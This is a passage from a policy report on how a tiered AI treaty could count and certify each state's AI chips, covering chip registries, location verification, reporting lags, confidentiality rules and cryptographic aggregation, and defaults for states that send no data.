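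The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) makes a similar comparison for chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Members declare how much of each listed chemical they traded with each country, and OPCW staff note a discrepancy when the importer's and exporter's figures differ by more than a set amount. Discrepancies have been common, partly because governments understood "import" and "export" differently. In 2008 the members agreed that the words mean physical movement from one territory to another and exclude goods in transit.

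A chip treaty should adopt a definition like that before the first reports are due and require importers to name the source. It should also let the certifier see both the exporter's and the importer's data on each shipment. Under the ozone system's rules, an exporter that doesn't ask for the import data may never learn of a mismatch.

### Chip registries

A registry would replace much of this reconstruction with an entry for each chip listing its model, serial number, owner and site. Each sale or move would update the entry, and certified destruction would close it. The state's total could be added up from the open entries, without customs codes or assumed lifetimes.

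Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow.

A rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips recently turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Its assembler, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack in late 2025, The Rakyat Post reported. Gigabyte had obtained its export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. It could identify the first buyer from its records, but had to ask that customer what happened next. A registry could have traced the rack further only if that customer and every later owner had been required to report transfers.

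Bloomberg's reporters did something close to a ledger check on one company, according to Epoch AI. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did, but a gap of 37 per cent is large enough to justify an investigation. Finding the gap required both the import figures and a count at the sites.

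### Location verification

A registry would still depend on owners to report honestly. Location verification would let the chip itself supply some of the evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit:

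maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer proves little, since ordinary network delays could cause it.

Locating chips this way works better for export controls than for a tiered treaty. American officials mainly want to know that a chip is not in China, but a treaty certifier has to know which country to count it in. A circle of 750 kilometres around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and part of Indonesia. More servers would narrow the area, but it could still be unclear which country a chip near a border is in.

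Scher and Thiergart see two advantages over inspections: nobody needs physical access to the chips, and the check may reveal only their general location. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts that key. They expect chips would need better protection against tampering before the method is used. Their proposal relies on newly made chips or on a second processor added beside existing ones, so older chips would need that retrofit or an ordinary inspection.

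In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Its sponsors introduced the House version in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by early December the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

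The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The requirement need not involve signals and landmark servers. An earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. Another bill, which would reward whistleblowers who report export violations, passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

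Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But Eastland reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced a new requirement for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. They will have to run a Nvidia program called Fleet Intelligence, which can show where their processors are when the US government carries out an audit.

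The main limitation of these measures for a treaty is their coverage. The Chip Security Act concerns chips that leave the United States, so it would not help count the chips that stay there or those that Huawei makes and sells in China. The location data would go to the US government, and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept an American government database as the source of its official total. A treaty would need to impose the same tracking duties on American and Chinese chipmakers and send the results to a body that both governments accept.

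## Data lags and revisions

A chip count describes a single day, but a treaty would use it to set a state's duties for months or years after. In that time the state buys more chips, and someone may find mistakes in the original count. The World Bank's income classes and the United Nations' list of least developed countries also rely on old data, which works fairly well because national incomes change slowly. AI computing capacity grows much faster, so a treaty can't simply copy their update schedules.

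### The World Bank's income classes

Every 1 July the World Bank sorts economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups. The groups help determine which countries can borrow on easy terms. The Bank uses gross national income (GNI) per head for the previous calendar year, and its country economists review and clear the estimates, according to a World Bank (2025) note on that year's update.

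The Bank converts local currencies into dollars using the Atlas method, which averages the exchange rate over three years after correcting the two earlier rates for differences in inflation. This reduces the effect that a currency collapse lasting a few months has on a country's class. The income figure itself still covers a single year.

The July 2026 update covered 218 economies, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Six moved up a group and none moved down. Vietnam moved up because its exports grew rapidly, but Jordan and Togo did so largely because of better measurement.

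Jordan's statisticians revised the national accounts using new surveys and data sources, and found that the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought. Zawya's *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank* (2026) reported that income per head rose from $4,430 to $5,260, above the new upper-middle-income threshold of $4,636. Adding nearly 10 per cent to the older figure gives about $4,850, which is also above the threshold, so Jordan probably belonged in the higher group a year earlier.

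The deciding factor in Togo's move out of the low-income group was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7 per cent. That cut alone raised income per head by about 13 per cent, and some growth also contributed to the move.

The new classes hold until the end of June 2027. The World Bank updates its database every quarter, according to *What's new in the World Development Indicators* (2026), but a revision in October does not change a country's class before the following July. Sri Lanka narrowly crossed the threshold for its new class in 2026, so a small downward revision could put it back below, but it would still keep that class until the end of June 2027. Lenders and governments can plan around a fixed list, but some of its entries may be wrong.

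They also accept old figures. Measured from the middle of the year, income data for 2025 is about a year old when the classes take effect and two years old when the classes expire.

### Leaving the list of least developed countries

The UN's process is much slower. Its list of least developed countries (LDCs) had 45 members in 2024. Members receive benefits such as duty-free access to export markets. The General Assembly decides which countries leave the list, on the advice of the Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 experts.

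The committee reviews the list every three years against three criteria. These are the thresholds for leaving and Bangladesh's figures, from the UN Committee for Development Policy's *2025 Monitoring Report* (2025):

| Criterion | Threshold | Bangladesh, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, three-year average | about $1,300 or more | $2,899 |
| Human assets index (health and education) | 66 or more | 77.8 |
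| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | 32 or less | 22.1 |

A country normally has to meet two of the three criteria in two consecutive reviews. The United Nations' *Graduation process and the CDP* describes the steps involved. The committee's staff show the country their preliminary data so that both sides can settle discrepancies, and the government gives its views. After the second pass, the committee may recommend that the country leave the category. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) then endorses the recommendation, and the Assembly sets a date, usually three years ahead. Even without delays, a country waits about six years after its first pass.

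The data are older than the World Bank's. Bangladesh's income figure for 2025 is the average for 2021 to 2023, and the two indices generally lag by up to two years. Some of the source data have also been poor. In July 2024 Bangladesh's central bank disclosed that official export figures for the first ten months of the fiscal year were about $10 billion too high because the revenue authority had entered some shipments more than once.

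None of this put Bangladesh's result in doubt, because it was far past the thresholds. It passed the reviews of 2018 and 2021, and in November 2021 the Assembly gave it five years to prepare instead of three because of the pandemic, which set its departure for 24 November 2026. A new government took office in February 2026 and the next day asked for three more years.

The committee found that Bangladesh had exceeded all three thresholds "by a significant margin" and was very unlikely to fall back below them soon, The Financial Express reported. The committee accepted that an extension was appropriate but preferred one shorter than three years, according to the newspaper's *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). All five earlier extensions had been for three years.

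The Assembly granted Bangladesh and Nepal the full three years on 29 October 2026. No country spoke against the decision, according to bdnews24's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). The resolution cited conflicts, disruption to energy supplies and uncertainty over trade. It also cited Bangladesh's political transition, although the UN's rules do not recognise such transitions as grounds for delay, as Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* explains.

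If nothing else changes, Bangladesh will leave the list of least developed countries (LDCs) in November 2029, eleven years after it first met the criteria for leaving. Most of that wait came from the procedure and the extensions, and very little from slow statistics. The delay is defensible because 73 per cent of Bangladesh's exports benefit from LDC preferences, and its exporters need time to adjust. A state that moves up a tier in an AI treaty would also want time to prepare, but the treaty exists to control what the state could do during that time.

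### How far computing capacity outruns its record

If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year and the latest figure is *L* years old, then:

current figure = recorded figure × *g*^*L*

If an economy grows by 5 per cent a year, a lag of 18 months leaves the current figure about 8 per cent above the recorded one (1.05^1.5 ≈ 1.08). The gap can be much larger for computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the same lag would make the current figure almost 4 times the recorded one (2.5^1.5 ≈ 3.95).

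That rate describes the largest machines, and a country's total may grow faster or slower. China's official computing figures, given earlier, are the closest thing to a national rate. They grew 2.77 times in the year to June 2026 but by only 16 per cent in the last quarter of that year. For each rate, the table shows the current figure as a multiple of the recorded one. The last column shows how long State A would take to grow from 800,000 H100-equivalents, its total in the earlier examples, to the top-tier line of one million.

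| Growth rate | 3-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag | From 800,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 4.6 years |
| 16% a quarter (China, spring 2026) | 1.16 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 4.5 months |
| 2.5 times a year (leading AI supercomputers) | 1.26 | 2.50 | 3.95 | 2.9 months |
| 2.77 times a year (China, year to June 2026) | 1.29 | 2.77 | 4.61 | 2.6 months |

Suppose an AI treaty copied the World Bank's calendar. State A counts 800,000 H100-equivalents on 31 December, and this count sets State A's tier from 1 July to the following 30 June. If its stock grew 2.5-fold each year, State A would have about 1.26 million when the classification took effect and 3.2 million when it expired. It would have middle-tier duties throughout, although nobody had lied or made a mistake.

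The UN's three-year preparatory period would be worse still, because at the same growth rate State A's capacity would increase almost sixteenfold before its new duties began.

Averaging also adds to the lag. The three-year average in the LDC criteria keeps one good harvest from pushing a country off the list, and a yearly average of compute would similarly keep a short rental contract from reclassifying a state. But a state that ended the year with one million H100-equivalents, after growing 2.5 times during the year, would have a yearly average of only about 655,000. Its average for the last quarter would be about 890,000. A quarterly average is probably the better compromise, perhaps with a lower threshold to allow for the remaining gap.

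The formula assumes smooth growth, which is reasonable for China and much less so for a smaller state. One new data centre with 250,000 H100-equivalents would take State A from 800,000 to 1.05 million almost as soon as the operator switched it on. The old count might have been accurate until then.

### What fresher figures would cost

The simplest remedy is to report more often and sooner. The table compares four arrangements. The third column shows how far the current total could exceed the recorded one just before a new figure arrives, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year.

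| Arrangement | Oldest figure in use | Current ÷ recorded | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly count, in force from 6 to 18 months later | 18 months | 3.95 | duties far out of date |
| Quarterly count, due within 30 days | 4 months | 1.36 | four returns a year, with less time to check each one |
| Monthly count, due within 30 days | 2 months | 1.16 | twelve returns a year, most of them unchecked |
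| Notice of each large addition within 14 days | 2 weeks | 1.04 | a running count at every large operator |

The extra work falls mainly on the office that collects the returns. Bangladesh's statistics bureau lacked the staff and resources to track the economy through the year, so the IMF helped it start a quarterly GDP series, which it first published in 2023. The UN Committee for Development Policy describes agreements with the agencies that supply the data, which set a calendar for sharing it. A state with a million H100-equivalents can afford a larger office, but it will still depend on companies to send their counts on time.

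Faster reporting also makes the data less accurate. An operator that has 30 days to count its chips may copy last quarter's number for a site it hasn't visited. An inspectorate could not visit every large site in a month, so most monthly figures would be unverified declarations. Quarterly returns seem about right for states near a threshold. A yearly return would be enough for a state with 5,000 H100-equivalents, because if its stock grew 2.5-fold each year, it would take almost six years to reach one million.

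To catch sudden jumps, the treaty could require State A to file an event notice within 14 days when a new site opens, a large shipment arrives or a rental contract begins, if the addition covers more than half the remaining distance to the reclassification threshold. With a threshold of 1 million H100-equivalents, a state at 800,000 would have to report any addition above 100,000. Without such a rule, a site that opened the day after a quarterly count would not appear in the official total for four months.

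A state has a reason not to send a notice, because doing so brings it heavier duties. The treaty would therefore need a penalty for failing to send one, such as the backdated duties in the EU's AI Act. If the treaty also required notices of chip transfers, as the MIRI draft does, the certifier could use them to update the official total. Outsiders could check a notice against satellite images of the site.

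A certifier could instead estimate the current figure by multiplying the last good count by a recent growth rate. This requires no new returns, but the growth rate can change quickly. China's official capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS. A certifier who expected the same growth over the next six months would have estimated about 3,200 EFLOPS for June 2026, 47 per cent above the published figure of 2,185. An estimate of June's capacity made in March, using the first quarter's growth, would have been only 2 per cent too high.

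This is a single test on figures that China reported about itself, but it suggests using such estimates only over a few months. They may also be unfair, since a state could move up a tier because of chips that nobody had counted and that it might never have bought. A warning line would be easier to defend. With a lag of four months and growth of 2.5 times a year, a state recorded at about 740,000 could already be at one million. Crossing 740,000 could therefore oblige a state to report monthly and prepare for inspectors, without changing its tier.

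The last option is to accept some lag but put it on a fixed schedule. Statisticians call a dataset as it stood on a given date a vintage. A treaty could name a date each quarter, say the last day of the month after the count, and use that date's vintage to determine every state's tier for the next three months. The World Bank does much the same with a yearly vintage. States would know their duties in advance, and nobody could change a country's tier by timing a correction. The drawback is that the certifier would sometimes have to use a number it knew to be wrong, though for three months rather than a year.

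Fixed vintages and event notices conflict unless the treaty specifies which takes precedence. If the vintage always does, State A could open its 250,000-chip site on the first day of the quarter and keep its middle-tier duties until the next quarter. A sensible exception would let a notified addition change the tier at once, while ordinary corrections to old data would wait for the next vintage.

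### Whether a revision should undo a past classification

Suppose State A spends a year in the middle tier, and an auditor then finds that its total was above the top-tier threshold the whole time. The treaty could let that year's classification stand or move State A to the top tier retroactively.

When a revision reflects new information, past classifications should probably stand. Jordan's government could not have known the results of surveys it had not yet carried out, and the World Bank raised Jordan's classification starting in July 2026 without treating the earlier one as a breach. Countries would also have less reason to improve their statistics if every improvement could create liabilities for earlier years. A new conversion factor between chips should likewise apply only from the next vintage.

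Other governments and companies rely on the official tier too. If an exporting country licensed a shipment to State A because State A was in the middle tier, a revision two years later should not turn that shipment into a violation.

Bangladesh's export error was different, since the duplicate entries were in the revenue authority's own records. A treaty could use this distinction to decide whether a state owes back payments. If the correct figure was available from records that the state or its companies held at the time, the state would pay the contributions it would have owed. If the correct figure depends on a later survey or method, the state would pay nothing. The certifier would not have to prove intent, which was hard to establish even in Greece. Fines, however, would require evidence of deliberate misreporting.

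Under this test, governments could avoid paying by keeping poor records, so the treaty would have to specify which records each operator must keep, such as purchase invoices, serial numbers and electricity bills.

If State A had been wrongly placed in the top tier for six months, the treaty could refund its extra contributions but could not undo the inspections. A correction that lowers a state's total should therefore take effect quickly, perhaps within 30 days instead of at the next vintage, if inspectors have confirmed it.

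Fast growth makes many of these disputes smaller. Suppose a state has 1,040,000 H100-equivalents but is certified under the treaty at 900,000. If its computing grows at 16 per cent a quarter, its certified total will pass one million at the next quarterly count, even with the same undercount, so the dispute will cover about three months of duties. At 5 per cent a year, the undercount would keep it below one million for more than two years. Past classifications will therefore matter more, and be worth more legal effort, if the growth of computing slows.

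Whatever the rule, each determination needs to name the data vintage it used, and the certifier has to keep that vintage available. Bangladesh's income per head was $2,684 in the 2024 review, according to Ajker Patrika, but the committee's later data series gives $2,724 for the same review. The committee attributes such differences to revisions, new sources and changes of method. The gap is harmless here because both figures are about twice the threshold. But if a state were at 980,000, someone who found different totals in two official tables would reasonably suspect that a government had put pressure on the certifier.

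Showing countries their preliminary data, as the UN does, could prevent some revisions. A quarterly system would leave perhaps ten days for this, enough to spot a site that the register lists twice. The certifier should publish both the preliminary and the final figure, because a state just over the threshold would have a strong incentive to use those ten days to get back under it by reporting a few thousand chips as broken.

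## Keeping company and state secrets while certifying totals

If a certifier publishes its national totals, other governments can check its work, but a cloud company may also be able to work out how many chips its main competitor owns, even though the totals name no company. In many countries, a few companies are likely to hold most of the AI chips, and each could subtract its own chips from the total to estimate what the others have.

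### What companies and governments want to hide

| Information | Who could use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | rival companies, thieves, military planners | judging a company's capacity, choosing a target |
| Customers | rival cloud companies | luring away the largest ones |
| Size and timing of training runs | rival developers | guessing when a new model will appear and how good it will be |
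| Military use | foreign armed forces | estimating what the state can do in a war |

The industry also has more valuable secrets, such as the model weights, algorithms and user data that Baker and colleagues mention. A certifier that only counts chips needs none of these, so it has a smaller confidentiality problem than an inspector who checks what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues also observe that past verification schemes had to avoid leaks that endangered a country's security, while leaks of trade secrets mattered less. This suggests that military sites are more likely than company secrets to make an AI treaty fail.

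Compute trackers already publish rough estimates of some of this information for many large sites. The remaining secrets are mostly the exact numbers, the customers and the sites that nobody has found.

### How a total exposes a company

Suppose that when State A had 800,000 H100-equivalents, three companies held them all. X had 500,000, Y had 280,000 and Z had 20,000. Even if the certifier published only the total, Y could subtract its own chips and learn that X had at most 520,000, which is only 4 per cent above the true figure.

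Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish the turnover of an industry with few firms. A common test is the p-percent rule, which SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting business statistics, recommends over the alternatives. The second-largest company can make the closest estimate of the largest, so the rule treats a total as unsafe if:

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

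The left side is the amount the smaller companies hold between them, which is also the error in the second company's estimate. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British official statisticians, illustrates the rule with p set at 10. State A's total fails at that level because Z's 20,000 is less than 10 per cent of X's 500,000. The smaller companies would need at least 50,000 between them for the total to pass.

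Counting the companies would not have caught this. Many offices require at least three contributors to a figure, and State A has three.

The rule also assumes that Y knows nothing about Z. If Y could guess Z's holdings to within 50 per cent, it could estimate X's to within 10,000, or 2 per cent. SDCTools gives a stricter version, in which *q* is the percentage error in the second company's estimate of the smaller companies' holdings. A total is unsafe if the smaller companies hold less than *p* ÷ *q* times the largest company's figure. With *p* at 10 and *q* at 50, Z would need at least 100,000 chips for the total to be safe. Trackers already estimate the holdings of many chip owners, so the stricter version seems right for a treaty.

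Statisticians also keep the value of *p* secret, because a contributor that knows it can estimate another's figure more closely. Suppose Z had 60,000 chips. The total of 840,000 would pass at 10 per cent, and Y's estimate for X would be 560,000, or 12 per cent too high. But if Y knows that *p* is 10, it also knows that the certifier would have withheld the total unless Z had at least a tenth as many chips as X. Y can then work out that X has at most 560,000 ÷ 1.1, or about 509,000, which is less than 2 per cent above the true figure. Governments could hardly keep *p* secret after negotiating it into a treaty, so the certifier would have to choose it internally.

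Companies can agree to publication, but one company's agreement may not be enough. If X agreed and Y did not, the test would apply to Y's holdings instead. X could estimate those to within 20,000, about 7 per cent of Y's 280,000, so the total would still fail the 10 per cent test and publication would need Y's agreement too.

Withholding State A's figure may not help either. If the certifier publishes a world total and the figures for all other states, anyone can work out State A's by subtraction. Statisticians deal with this by withholding a second figure, which here would mean hiding the total of a state that had no confidentiality problem.

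A company can also learn about a competitor by subtracting the previous total from the current one. If State A's total rises by 100,000 in a quarter when Y bought nothing, Y can guess that X has opened a large site. Fast growth requires quarterly counts, which would give competitors four chances a year to make such guesses.

These leaks can also make the count less accurate. SDCTools warns that companies may refuse to answer the next survey or give wrong numbers if they expect a published figure to reveal their data.

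### What the tier alone reveals

The certifier could publish only each state's tier. While State A is in the middle tier, Y knows that the state's total is below one million. Y can subtract its own 280,000 and learn that X and Z together have less than 720,000, but that is a poor estimate of X's 500,000.

A move between tiers reveals more. Suppose Y knows that State A's computing grows by about 16 per cent a quarter. If State A was below one million last quarter and is above it now, its total is probably between 1 million and 1.16 million. If Y has grown to 350,000, then X and Z together have between 650,000 and 810,000. That range is much narrower than before, although Y still can't tell how much of it belongs to X and how much to Z.

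Other parts of the treaty could also reveal a state's total. If each state's contribution to the inspectorate depended on its number of chips, anyone could calculate that number from the published budget. A public notice that a state had crossed a warning line at 740,000 would reveal that its total was between 740,000 and one million. Contributions should therefore be the same for every state in a tier, or at least be set in broad bands, and warnings should be sent to the state privately.

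### Confidentiality clauses in four existing systems

Nuclear safeguards have the strictest clause. Under the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It may share information with its own Board and with staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. It may publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A tiered treaty could not require that agreement for publishing tiers, because a state could then block the publication of its own tier.

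Two other provisions would suit AI better. A state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves the country. A data centre could likewise keep its detailed register on site, where inspectors would read it. The second provision covers nuclear material that a state withdraws from safeguards for a military use its agreements permit. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement must not involve classified knowledge of the military activity. A state could similarly declare that its armed forces have 30,000 H100-equivalents without disclosing what they compute. Those chips would still have to count towards its tier, because otherwise states near the line would claim a military need for chips to keep them out of the total. However, inspectors might have no way to check the declared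 number.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The state that supplies information can designate it as confidential, and the OPCW, which administers the convention, handles it according to its sensitivity. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. The head of the OPCW must investigate suspected breaches, and a special commission hears disputes between a member and the OPCW. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses business because of a leak can't expect compensation from it.

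The annex also entitles members to the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including one another's declarations. This is more open than nuclear safeguards, and it lets other governments check the certifier against that data.

The IMF rule described earlier protects companies by letting members withhold from the IMF any details that would reveal a single company's affairs. Under the same rule in an AI treaty, State A could refuse to report its national total by arguing, almost correctly, that the total reveals X's affairs. A treaty should let states withhold such details from the public but never from the certifier.

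According to UNEP's 1991 report, the ozone Secretariat kept production and trade figures confidential, but not consumption totals, which the parties might need to prove compliance. Some manufacturers had given their governments production data on condition that it stay secret, and a group of experts recommended publishing such data only where doing so would not break an existing promise.

The same experts asked whether producers would report their exports to an accounting firm, which would combine the figures and pass on only the results. An accounting firm could add up chip counts in the same way, but its total for State A would still fail the p-percent rule.

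### Breaches and accusations

The best-known misuse of an inspectorate happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM searched the country for banned weapons. Governments had lent it many of its inspectors, and Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

The disclosure came after Iraq had stopped cooperating and the inspectors had left, but it made a return under the same body much harder. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. Inspections resumed only in November 2002. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion if most of its chip experts were on loan from American or Chinese agencies.

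An accusation can disrupt inspections even without proof. In June 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, accusing them of false reporting and of disclosing information too early. The agency stood by the inspectors, but Iran could bar them because the standard agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors. Repeated refusals can be referred to the agency's Board. A chip treaty would probably need a similar right of objection, with a limit on how often a state can use it.

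### Sealed commitments

Cryptography can reduce the number of people who have to keep a secret. The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that its owner cannot alter later:

1. For each site, a company writes down the location, the chip models and the number of chips, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs this entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the entry, or find a different entry that gives the same code.
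3. The company sends the codes to the certifier before a fixed deadline and keeps the entries.
4. The certifier picks a site to challenge. The company opens that entry and reveals its random number.
5. The certifier recalculates the code. If it matches, inspectors can compare the entry with the racks.

The random number is necessary because a chip count is easy to guess. Without it, anyone who knew the rest of the entry could use a laptop to try every count from zero to a million in seconds and find the one that gives the right code.

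Commitments are sealed codes that fix a company's answers before it knows which sites inspectors will visit. The certifier sees only the entries it challenges, so a leak would expose perhaps ten sites instead of a hundred. But the certifier can't add up sealed codes of this kind, so it would still need to get the total from another source.

Another kind of commitment solves that. It uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number:

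commitment = *g*^count × *h*^random number

Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so multiplying the three companies' commitments gives a commitment to their total, 500,000 + 280,000 + 20,000. If State A's own statistical authority knows all three counts and random numbers, it can then produce a "range proof", which proves to a foreign government that the sealed total is below one million without revealing the total. Such a proof can be under a kilobyte long, and an ordinary computer can check it in a fraction of a second.

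### Joint computation

Companies may not want even their own government to see their counts. In that case they can use joint computation, which cryptographers call secure multiparty computation. Each company splits its count into three random-looking pieces and sends one to each of three servers. State A, a rival state and the treaty body could run one server each. Here the arithmetic wraps around at 10 million, as on a car's mileage counter:

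| Company | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7,210,000 | 4,930,000 | 8,360,000 | 500,000 |
| Y | 1,640,000 | 9,150,000 | 9,490,000 | 280,000 |
| Z | 3,870,000 | 2,050,000 | 4,100,000 | 20,000 |
| Subtotal | 2,720,000 | 6,130,000 | 1,950,000 | 800,000 |

One or two pieces show nothing about a company's count, so only all three servers together could recover it. If the servers announced their subtotals, everyone would learn the total of 800,000, and Y could again estimate X's holdings to within 4 per cent. The servers therefore keep the subtotals secret and run further steps that compare the hidden total with one million and reveal only whether it is above or below.

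This has worked outside the laboratory. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used such a system to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Three servers calculated the market price from encrypted bids in about half an hour, and nobody saw any individual farmer's bid. A comparison for a few dozen chip owners would be a smaller job.

The treaty should also allow only one run of the comparison per quarter and tie each company's input to its earlier commitment. Otherwise, Y could repeat the comparison with different invented counts, find the exact count at which the answer changes, and work out the combined total that X and Z hold.

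### What these tools cannot prove

Checking whether three numbers add up to a million takes very little computing. But a cryptographic proof that a long calculation ran correctly typically takes thousands of times as much computing as the calculation itself, which rules it out for a large training run.

The cheaper methods that Baker and colleagues study still have unsolved problems, including how to confirm from the data passing between chips that a cluster ran only the declared work. A treaty can avoid these problems by classifying states by chip count, but if it uses the largest training run, it faces them unless it accepts the developer's word.

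Even the proofs that take little computation don't show whether the inputs are true. If X has 500,000 chips and commits to 460,000, the commitment still opens correctly and the committed figures still add up, but the comparison may give the wrong answer. Inspectors have to find the missing 40,000, or someone has to report them. A sealed register makes it harder for X to change its false figure later, but mathematics cannot show that a building is missing from the register.

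Cryptography may matter less than who sees the register. Krawec suggests that companies would be more willing to list their hardware if the list went privately to a central authority, as nuclear declarations do. Cryptographic commitments and joint computation are most useful when governments don't trust that authority, since otherwise ordinary encryption and access rules may be enough.

### Letting other states check the certifier

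The secrecy that protects company and state data also hides a certifier's mistakes. If a certifier announces only that a rival state is in the middle tier, other governments can't tell whether the certifier counted correctly, made an error or gave in to pressure.

The OPCW had a dispute of this kind over an attack in Douma, Syria. In its 2019 report, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Someone then leaked an internal engineering assessment that the gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. An OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and Russia used the leaked material to attack the report. The leak did not show that the report was wrong, but it was how outsiders first learned of the internal disagreement. A certifier could avoid some of this by recording dissenting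 views in the file that member governments see.

A certifier could disclose more the closer a state is to the reclassification threshold. For a state with 5,000 H100-equivalents, the tier and a short note on the method are enough. For one with 980,000, other governments need to see the total, the conversion factors and the adjustments for missing or broken chips. They could read these in a secure room, without site addresses or company names, and ask the certifier to open a few sealed entries in front of inspectors from both sides. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a determination that rivals can't check probably won't convince them. The public could get the tier and the reasons for it.

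The certifier could publish exact totals after three years, so that researchers could compare them with shipment records and other evidence that had emerged since. If a state's computing grows 2.5-fold each year, a three-year-old total is only about a sixteenth of its present capacity and of little use to a competitor. Site addresses and military figures should stay secret for longer, because buildings stay in place and an army may use them for decades.

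## Provisional classification when verified data are missing

A provisional classification is a temporary tier that sets a state's duties for the next quarter when the certifier has no national total to certify. The total may be missing because a war stops the state from counting its chips, companies refuse to answer their government, or the government sends no return. The default that drafters choose will affect how many states bother to report.

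### Four defaults and whom they reward

Two hypothetical states submit no data. The first was in the middle tier last year and has since grown to 1,040,000 H100-equivalents, although outside estimates put it at 900,000. The second is a poor country in the lowest tier, with about 5,000 H100-equivalents and no office that could count them.

| Default | Large state that hides its growth | Small state that cannot count |
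|---|---|---|
| Keep the old tier | middle | lowest |
| Assume the next tier up | top | middle |
| Use the best estimate | middle | lowest |
| Leave the state unclassified | no tier | no tier |

Keeping a state in its old tier when verified data are missing rewards states that have passed the threshold for a higher tier since their last count. A state whose count has fallen will report promptly to get lighter duties, so most of the missing reports would come from states whose counts have risen.

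Placing a state in the next tier up when data are missing removes that reward, but it penalizes the small state for having no statisticians. Other countries could also exploit the rule. If the treaty counts computing by user, an operator in a rival state could push State A up a tier by refusing to release its customer records.

Using the best estimate rewards states that hide their chips well. A state will send data to correct an estimate that is too high but not one that is too low, so most of the errors left in the official table will be underestimates.

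Leaving states unclassified most benefits those with the heaviest duties. If duties depend on having a tier, a top-tier state could avoid all of them by not reporting.

The ozone treaty applied a harsh default to countries outside it. Members had to restrict trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, except those that submitted data showing they already met the treaty's limits. Victor found that by the end of 1995 the Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 such states and accepted 13 of them. These states had no duty to report, but they stood to lose trade if they didn't.

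### A favourable class with a time limit

Developing countries that joined the Montreal Protocol got a gentler default. As described earlier, the Secretariat gave many of them the ten-year delay on the basis of partial data or none. In October 1994 the parties adopted Decision VI/5, which let the Secretariat continue to classify countries temporarily on "the information available". The text published by UNEP attaches several conditions to the favourable class:

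- It could last two years from the adoption of the decision.
- A country could get an extension of up to two more years, but only if it had asked the treaty's committees for help with its data.
- A country would lose the class if it didn't report its base-year data within a year of the Multilateral Fund approving its national programme and support for its institutions. The parties could make exceptions.

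The decision also dealt with temporary classifications that turned out to be wrong. If a country lost the favourable class, the Fund would finish paying for projects it had already approved but would not approve new ones. If a country gained the favourable class, the parties cancelled its unpaid contributions for the years in that class and let it use whatever remained of the ten-year delay. They urged such countries not to ask the Fund to pay for national programmes, unless the Secretariat had first classified the country without complete data and complete data later showed that the classification was wrong.

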